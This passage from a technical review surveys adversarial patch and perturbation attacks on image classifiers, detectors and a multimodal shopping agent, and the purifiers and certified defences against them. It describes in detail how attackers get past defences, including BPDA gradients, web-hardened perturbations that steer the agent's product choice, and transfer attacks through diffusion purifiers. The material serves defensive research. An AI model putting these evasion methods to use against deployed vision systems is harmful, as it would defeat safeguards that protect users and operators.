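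| Defence | Patch size in pixels | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% |
| LGS | 52 by 52 | 75% | 5% |
| LGS | 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 52 by 52 | 49% | 8% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had reported that BPDA succeeded against LGS on only 18% of images. But LGS turns much of the patch black, so the identity approximates it poorly in the region the attacker controls. The identity also omits information in the gradient of the darkening step, which shows that a smoother patch loses less brightness. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) later repeated the weaker test. BPDA sharply reduced the accuracy of digital watermarking but lowered that of LGS by only about seven points,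 so LGS again looked much stronger than it is.

### Patches that lack the trait

An attacker can also design a patch without the feature a defence detects. This may weaken the patch, and the defence's usefulness depends on how much.

In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) found that designing a patch to evade their preprocessor made it much less effective. The preprocessor blanks regions with strong high frequencies or many saturated hues, and replaces colours that are rare in the training images. They tested it on an object detector in a driving simulator, measuring mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. An ordinary patch lowered the undefended detector's score from 44.7% to 19.3%, and the preprocessor restored it to 44.3%. A greyscale patch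 divided by a white cross, designed to evade the checks, lowered the defended score only to 38.0%. However, each attack ran for only 100 steps, so a longer search might have found a stronger patch.

Tarchoun and colleagues tried to evade Jedi by limiting the patch's entropy. During the attack, they repeatedly replaced some of the patch's colours with similar ones already in it. The resulting patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it must fit a lot of information into a small area. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, and a better search might find stronger patches with few colours.

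Their test also used a patch meant to work on many images. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) makes a separate patch for each image, which is much easier than making one patch that works on many. It starts from the image's own pixels and chooses a region that matters to the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It then multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which changes the pixel's brightness but not its hue. In a study, 28 participants correctly identified the altered image in only 4.2% of cases.

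The next table shows how often patches made the classifier output "toaster" after each defence had processed the image. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find and repair them. The attacks were not adapted to the defences.

| Attack | Jedi | Digital watermarking | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early printable patch | 46.8% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 35.5% |
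| LaVAN | 50.9% | 54.0% | 3.8% | 53.2% |
| IAP | 78.6% | 89.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

A plausible explanation for the digital watermarking result is that in about 70% of IAP images, the point that most influenced the classifier lay outside the patch, so a search for influential pixels would probably miss the patch. However, IAP patches covered 14% of the image, and Dutta and Zhang note that smaller ones work less well.

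IAP also violates the premise of *PAD* (2024), a defence that looks for regions whose content is unrelated to their surroundings, but Dutta and Zhang did not test IAP against it.

### Natural-looking patches and object detectors

Some attackers use an image generator to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog printed on a shirt. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared these with conventional adversarial patches on systems that locate people in photographs. The table gives average precision for detecting people. NAPGuard is a network trained to find patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike clean images.

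| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (ordinary) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| T-SEA (ordinary) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

Natural-looking patches did much less damage, so the defences had less to repair. But PAD still gained more than 13 points against DM-NAP, while NAPGuard gained less than three and SAC almost nothing, so NAPGuard and SAC left much of the damage unrepaired.

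Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between the two types of patch. They attribute the defences' failures to training on too few natural-looking patches. Retraining on a broader collection raised NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP from 71.4 to 85.7 on their test images. Gains against patch types absent from the collection varied widely. Against one such type, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but another retrained defence improved only from 18.3 to 22.4.

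Zheng and colleagues also adapted attacks to the defences. Adding a smoothness term to the attack's loss got past LGS, while Jedi held up better, in line with its designers' own test. PAD was barely affected, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising an attack through its complex segmentation model. The same difficulty protected many earlier preprocessors until someone found a better gradient, so the result is weak evidence that PAD is robust.

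### Limiting what any region can do

Other defences limit how much any small region of the image can affect the predicted label, whatever the patch looks like. Some can then prove that no patch up to a given size changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing against a particular attack gives an upper bound.

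Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence by tracking intervals through the network. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its value. If a unit computes 2a − b + c and only b lies inside the patch, the unit's output can vary by at most 1. Each layer passes its intervals on to the next. The image is certified if, for every patch position, the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score.

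The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced clean accuracy from 66.5% to 33.9%, and certified accuracy against patches of 5 by 5 pixels was 24.9%. A larger network reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet.

Another approach uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. This restriction also limits what the network can recognise. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best such defences had a clean accuracy of about 55% on ImageNet, while ordinary classifiers reached 80 to 90%.

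PatchCleanser works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, and apply every mask in the set on top of it.
3. If all these doubly masked images get the same label as the single mask gave, return that label.
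4. If no label passes this check, return the most common label from step 1.

The defence always returns the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Let A be a mask that hides the patch. Under A, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so it gets the correct label whichever second mask is added. If the label under A differs from the majority label, A passes the check in step 3. Any mask that gives a wrong label fails the check, because adding A hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is correct, all wrong labels fail the check and step 4 returns the majority label.

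On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image.

### What the guarantees assume and cost

The defender has to choose the largest patch to defend against. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule for PatchCleanser: if the patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 224 by 224 image and a 32-pixel patch, masks 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart need six positions in each direction. That makes 36 single masks and 630 pairs, so a full certification requires classifying 666 masked images. The classifier must still recognise the image when two masks hide up to 16% of it.

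*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser with two traffic-sign classifiers, which certified only 1.7% of images with one and 4.8% with the other. Training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered the defended networks' accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, reduce computation by using a single round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly k times. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. The guarantee holds only if no patch can make a wrong label appear exactly k times, which the voting rule alone does not ensure.

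Most of these guarantees cover only one patch. Xiang and colleagues can extend theirs to several patches or other shapes, but this requires more masks. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation needed for ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, grows exponentially with the number of patches.

A larger patch also makes certification harder. IAP patches are 84 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. With six mask positions in each direction, PatchCleanser would need masks 107 pixels wide to cover a patch this size, and two of these masks could hide almost half the image.

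## When preprocessing protects

Certified patch defences guarantee a label whatever the patch looks like, as long as the patch is small enough. A denoiser can help give a similar guarantee against perturbations that cover the whole image. Even without a guarantee, preprocessing can help if the attacker does not know which preprocessor is in use, or has to fix the perturbation before the defender chooses one.

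### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier more stable by voting. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on these copies because they were not trained on very noisy images, so earlier designers retrained them on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it, so the system computes f(D(x + n)) for each noisy copy x + n.

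Suppose the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. No perturbation with an l_2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. Without a denoiser, the classifier labels 40% of the noisy copies "cat" and 35% "dog", which gives R = 0.25 · (−0.25 + 0.39), or about 0.03. With a denoiser, the classifier labels 90% "cat" and 5% "dog", which gives R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

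The formula follows from how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the cloud by r but does not change its shape. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that no classifier can give very different results on them. In the example, the perturbation can push the probability of "cat" no lower than Φ(1.28 − r/σ) and that of "dog" no higher than Φ(−1.64 + r/σ). These limits meet at about 43% when r reaches 0.73, so "dog" cannot overtake "cat" at any shorter distance.

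This argument uses only the length of the perturbation, so the guarantee does not need the pattern assumption. It covers a smooth shading and a pixel-by-pixel flicker of the same length equally. It also holds if the attacker knows every detail of the denoiser. Salman and colleagues point out that their denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows exactly, and not the attacker's perturbation.

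"Denoised Smoothing" compares denoisers trained to reproduce the clean image with denoisers trained to preserve the label that the classifier gives to the clean image. On CIFAR-10, training for the label gave higher certified accuracy, much as the denoiser guided by the classifier had beaten one trained on pixel error. When the classifier's gradients are unavailable, the denoiser can be trained on substitute classifiers instead. Denoisers trained this way protected commercial image classifiers from Microsoft Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, which could only be queried.

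The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no denoiser | 4 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Ordinary, denoiser trained on substitutes | 31 (56) | 12 (34) | 4 (30) |
| Ordinary, denoiser trained with its gradients | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | 6 (38) |
| Retrained on noisy images, no denoiser | 52 (70) | 39 (62) | 29 (50) |

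The denoiser lets the defender apply the guarantee to an existing classifier, but retraining the classifier works better. Clean accuracy falls from left to right because larger radii need more noise. Even if every copy gets the same label, R is limited to a few times σ because the defender can only estimate p_A from a finite sample.

The guaranteed distances are also very short. A perturbation with an l_2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by a third of a brightness level. An attacker with an l_infinity bound of 4/255 can reach an l_2 norm of about 6. The certificate rules out every attack within its radius, but most of the attacks researchers use to test purifiers lie far outside it.

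### Certificates for the wrong label

A certificate of this kind guarantees that nearby images get the same label as the input, but not that the label is correct. An attacker willing to go beyond the radius can look for an image well inside the region of a wrong class, where nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong label.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with Shadow Attack, which chooses a wrong label y′ and solves

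minimise L(f(x + d + n), y′) + λ₁ · TV(d) + λ₂ · C(d) + λ₃ · S(d)

The attack averages the loss L over 400 draws of the noise n, so it looks for a perturbation that works on nearly all of the noisy copies. TV is the perturbation's total variation, and keeping it low makes the perturbation smooth. A uniform colour shift has no total variation, so C separately limits the average change in each colour channel. S penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so the attack mostly lightens and darkens the picture without tinting it.

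This problem does not limit the perturbation's l_2 norm. A soft shading that changes each colour value by ten levels has a norm of about 15 in a 224 by 224 image, 30 times a certified radius of 0.5. Neither diffusion purification nor voting over noisy copies removes it.

The table compares the average certified radius of unmodified images with that of images from Shadow Attack.

| Data | Noise σ | Unmodified images | Shadow Attack |
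|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii than clean images at every noise level, so a user who trusted only labels with a large radius would have accepted the attacked images more readily. On ImageNet, the attacked images had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, because trying them all would have taken too long. An attacker who tried more labels might get larger radii.

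All these certificates are technically correct, since the original photograph lies outside the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues tested classifiers without a denoiser, but adding one would not extend the certificate to such large changes, and a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise is unlikely to remove broad shading. The proof therefore protects a system only if something else keeps the attacker's changes small in l_2 norm.

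### Attackers who do not know the preprocessor

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that randomised defences made classifiers more robust against grey-box attackers, who know the model but not the preprocessing applied to its inputs. It also reports that none of the defences it examined stopped a white-box attacker.

Lin and colleagues measured how well a purifier protects an agent in this situation. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, reads a rendered shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker controls the photograph of one wrong product and can change each pixel value by up to 64 brightness levels. For each page, they prepared eight perturbations using the undefended model. Five were low-frequency, and three were "web-hardened", meaning they were optimised to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.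 Without a defence, at least one of the eight made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

To make the comparison fair, Lin and colleagues chose preprocessors that each reduced clean accuracy by about three percentage points. Their main purifier, DC-4, is similar to DiffPure but faster, with four denoising steps. It adds extra noise to the regions that the agent's model attends to most.

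Against the web-hardened perturbations, DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy, while JPEG compression at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits and mild Gaussian noise kept at most 40.0%. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 31 to 56 points. A similar gap appeared on 273 further pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% and the simple transformations at most 44.0% against all eight perturbations. It also appeared with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

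The five low-frequency perturbations did not help the attacker. With all eight perturbations on the original 60 pages, DC-4 kept 87.5%. (The figure is slightly higher than 85.0%, probably because the purifier's results vary between runs.) The low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to almost nothing was different, because Kassis and colleagues computed it through the purifier. Lin and colleagues computed theirs on the undefended model, and a smooth perturbation that nobody has tested against the purifier may well fail.

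Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They shrank the attacked photographs to half size, compressed them at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged them again, as a website might. The low-frequency perturbations succeeded on 41 pages before this treatment and on 2 afterwards, while the web-hardened ones still succeeded on 31. Smoothness made perturbations harder to remove in many earlier tests, but here the attacker gained much more by preparing for the kind of processing the picture would undergo.

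Protection also depends on the choice of purifier. DiffCAP, which uses the input to determine when to stop adding noise, kept only 30.0%, no better than the simple transformations. A plain diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level kept 85.0% against all eight perturbations, although it lowered clean accuracy by four points instead of three. The amount of noise therefore seems to matter more than adapting it to each input. Very harsh JPEG compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

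### When that attacker learns about it

Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. The attacker computed exact gradients through the purifiers and used BPDA to approximate them for JPEG. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points and the accuracy under attack in percent.

| Preprocessor | Loss of clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker optimising through it |
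|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion purifier, fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the attended regions | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression lost four fifths of its robust accuracy, so it had worked mainly because the attacker was unaware of it. The purifiers kept more, which suggests they offer some protection even against an attacker who knows about them.

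The last column gives upper limits, however, and there are signs that a better attack would lower them. On 20 pages, running the attack three times as long and adding a restart lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, but DC-4's by only 2.5. On ten pages, raising the bound from 8 to 24 brightness levels lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy by only five points and did not lower DC-4's. Such small effects from a larger bound can indicate poor gradients, but ten pages are too few to tell. Neither check included the purifier with the best result, 80.8%.

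### Purifying attacks on amplitude and phase

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure against attacks that alter an image's waves directly. The Fourier transform gives each wave an amplitude M and a phase φ. The attacker multiplies the amplitudes by m, adds s to the phases and adds d to the pixels:

x′ = F⁻¹(M · m · e^{i(φ + s)}) + d

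F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The attacker finds m, s and d by gradient descent, with a penalty on the l_2 distance from the original. Amerehi and Healy tried the three kinds of change separately and in two combinations. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over these five attacks on ImageNet.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack | No attack, purified | Attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
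| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Purification undid nearly all the damage. In Amerehi and Healy's examples, the attack on the ResNet changed mostly high frequencies, while attacks on the other two networks changed mostly middle and low ones. The purifier protected those two networks at least as well, so it can evidently disrupt some low-frequency changes.

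But the attacker had optimised against the classifier alone, with a heavy penalty on distance. Attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool a classifier are generally easy to undo, as the early JPEG experiments showed. The result is good evidence about attackers who ignore the purifier. We can infer little from it about the low-frequency attack on DiffPure, which used gradients through the purifier and had no such penalty on l_2 distance.

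### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

An operator might hope to keep these benefits by hiding which purifier the system uses. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed attacks through one publicly available purifier, a fast diffusion model with three denoising steps. They ran PGD for 40 steps through it and a ResNet-50, averaging over five random draws per step, with a bound of 4/255. They then submitted the finished images to eight systems with the same ResNet-50 behind different purifiers.

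The attacker did not query these systems or use any information about their purifiers. The table shows the percentage of 500 images that each system misclassified. The columns differ in what the attacker placed in front of the ResNet-50 when computing the attack.

| Purifier in the attacked system | Nothing | Gaussian filter | Diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 72.4 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 99.8 | 94.2 |
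| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 54.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0 | 10.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 16.2 | 91.2 |

Attacks computed through the diffusion purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across all systems, and 79.5% across those with a purifier. Ordinary PGD, which ignored purification, averaged 25.7% across all systems and about 16% across those with a purifier. Some of the errors counted as successes came from the purifiers themselves, which caused between 2 and 13% of clean images to be misclassified.

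Wang and colleagues chose a small bound so that crude damage to the picture could not explain the successes. They used only one known purifier because attacks computed on several at once usually transfer better. The shared classifier is a more serious concern because it gives the attacker an advantage that many real attackers lack. The experiment does not show how well the attacks would transfer if the classifier were secret too.

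But the shared classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks computed through the Gaussian filter used the same classifier and hardly affected DiffPure or Divide-and-Conquer. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers leave similar weaknesses, and that an attacker does best to prepare for a strong purifier. They also warn that switching randomly between purifiers may not help, because one perturbation can defeat many of them.

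DC-4, the purifier that worked so well for the shopping agent, is a version of Divide-and-Conquer. Wang and colleagues ran that purifier with half as much noise and on a different task, so the two results are not directly comparable. Their attacker also prepared for some form of diffusion purification, whereas Lin and colleagues' unaware attacker prepared for JPEG, noise and blur. The 85.0% may therefore depend on the attacker failing to guess even the general type of defence.

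Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, had found the same pattern with simpler preprocessors on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew only that the defender disturbed the input, and prepared for strong Laplace noise. The resulting images lowered accuracy from above 92% to 23% with colour rounding, 24% with Gaussian noise and 3% with a compression method that removes some frequencies. Against attacks that assumed no defence, well-tuned preprocessors had restored accuracy to about 85%. When the attacker prepared for the compression method instead, accuracy with the other preprocessors stayed above 78%.

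Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial models without knowing how they were built, also note that an attacker can probably test altered images through a programming interface or a private account before using them in public. An operator who relies on secrecy would have to prevent such tests. Secrecy is more useful against people who reuse old attack images or run standard attack software on the model without its purifier, and a purifier may be enough to stop them.

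### When the perturbation comes first

So far the defender has chosen a preprocessor and the attacker has responded. The order is reversed when artists and photographers publish pictures with protective noise, a perturbation meant to stop image generators from editing a picture or imitating its style. Anyone who downloads the picture can then choose how to clean it, and the owner can no longer change the noise.

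A simple example shows why the order matters. Suppose that blurring removes a fine pattern but not a broad shading, and that a brightness correction removes the shading but not the pattern. If the cleaning method is fixed first, the person adding the perturbation can always pick the one that survives. If the perturbation is fixed first, the person cleaning the picture can always pick the method that removes it. In general, with V(d, g) for the effect that perturbation d still has after cleaning by g,

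max over d of min over g of V(d, g) ≤ min over g of max over d of V(d, g)

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker chooses the perturbation before the defender chooses the cleaning method. On the right side, the defender chooses first. Choosing last is therefore never a disadvantage, although the inequality does not show how large the advantage is.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six published protection methods. They optimised the protective noise against one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a bound of 16/255. They then cleaned the pictures, carried out 2,100 editing tasks and compared each result with the same edit of the unprotected original.

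Zhao and colleagues' best cleaner, EditorClean, uses a large image generator whose architecture differs from the one the owners had prepared for. It adds light Gaussian noise to the protected picture, then has the generator redraw the same scene without noise. They trained it for about four hours on some 2,000 ordinary pictures with artificial noise. They needed no protected images and no knowledge of the protection methods, and cleaning one picture took about a minute.

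The table gives the similarity between the edits as PSNR, a logarithmic measure in decibels. At a PSNR of 15, pixel values typically differ by about 45 brightness levels, and at 19 by about 29. The edits in the table used the same generator that the protection targeted.

| Protection | Not cleaned | JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
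| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| MIST | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

EditorClean brought the edits 2.8 to 5.5 decibels closer to those of the unprotected picture in every case, and plain JPEG compression also helped every time. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 22.2 after JPEG compression, so either some of the protection's effect remained or the cleaning caused damage of its own. IMPRESS, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the picture, made the edits worse for five of the six protections.

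However, someone who fails to clean a picture loses very little and can try another method. Zhao and colleagues stress that a single success is enough, because the cleaned copy can then be edited any number of times. The owner has to anticipate every cleaning method anyone might use later, including ones that do not exist yet. The protective noise already distorted the pictures noticeably, so there was little room to make it stronger.

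Owners can still prepare for likely preprocessing methods, just as attackers do. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this for JPEG compression, which social networks apply to most uploaded photographs. They wanted to stop people from training an image generator on a few photographs of someone's face and using it to make fakes. They found that at JPEG quality 50, only 56.5% of high-frequency energy survived compression, compared with at least 95% of low-frequency energy.

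Fardin and colleagues' method handles JPEG's rounding step as an attacker using BPDA would. The search begins with light compression at quality 95 and gradually includes harsher settings down to 50. Because the gradient reflects what compression removes, the protective noise moves towards low and middle frequencies. They report that, with a bound of 8/255, 91.3% of the protection survives JPEG and the method beats PhotoGuard at all nine quality settings they tried.

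The evidence is still thin because the experiments used only four images and measured how badly a generator reconstructed the protected pictures, not whether someone could still train it to produce convincing fakes. The protective noise was also designed to withstand JPEG compression, blurring, flipping and cropping, but not a generator that redraws the whole picture. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that noise optimised through one diffusion purifier might survive others, so an owner could try the same approach against cleaners like EditorClean. But smooth noise is easier to see, and the person who downloads the picture would still choose the cleaning method after the owner had added the noise.
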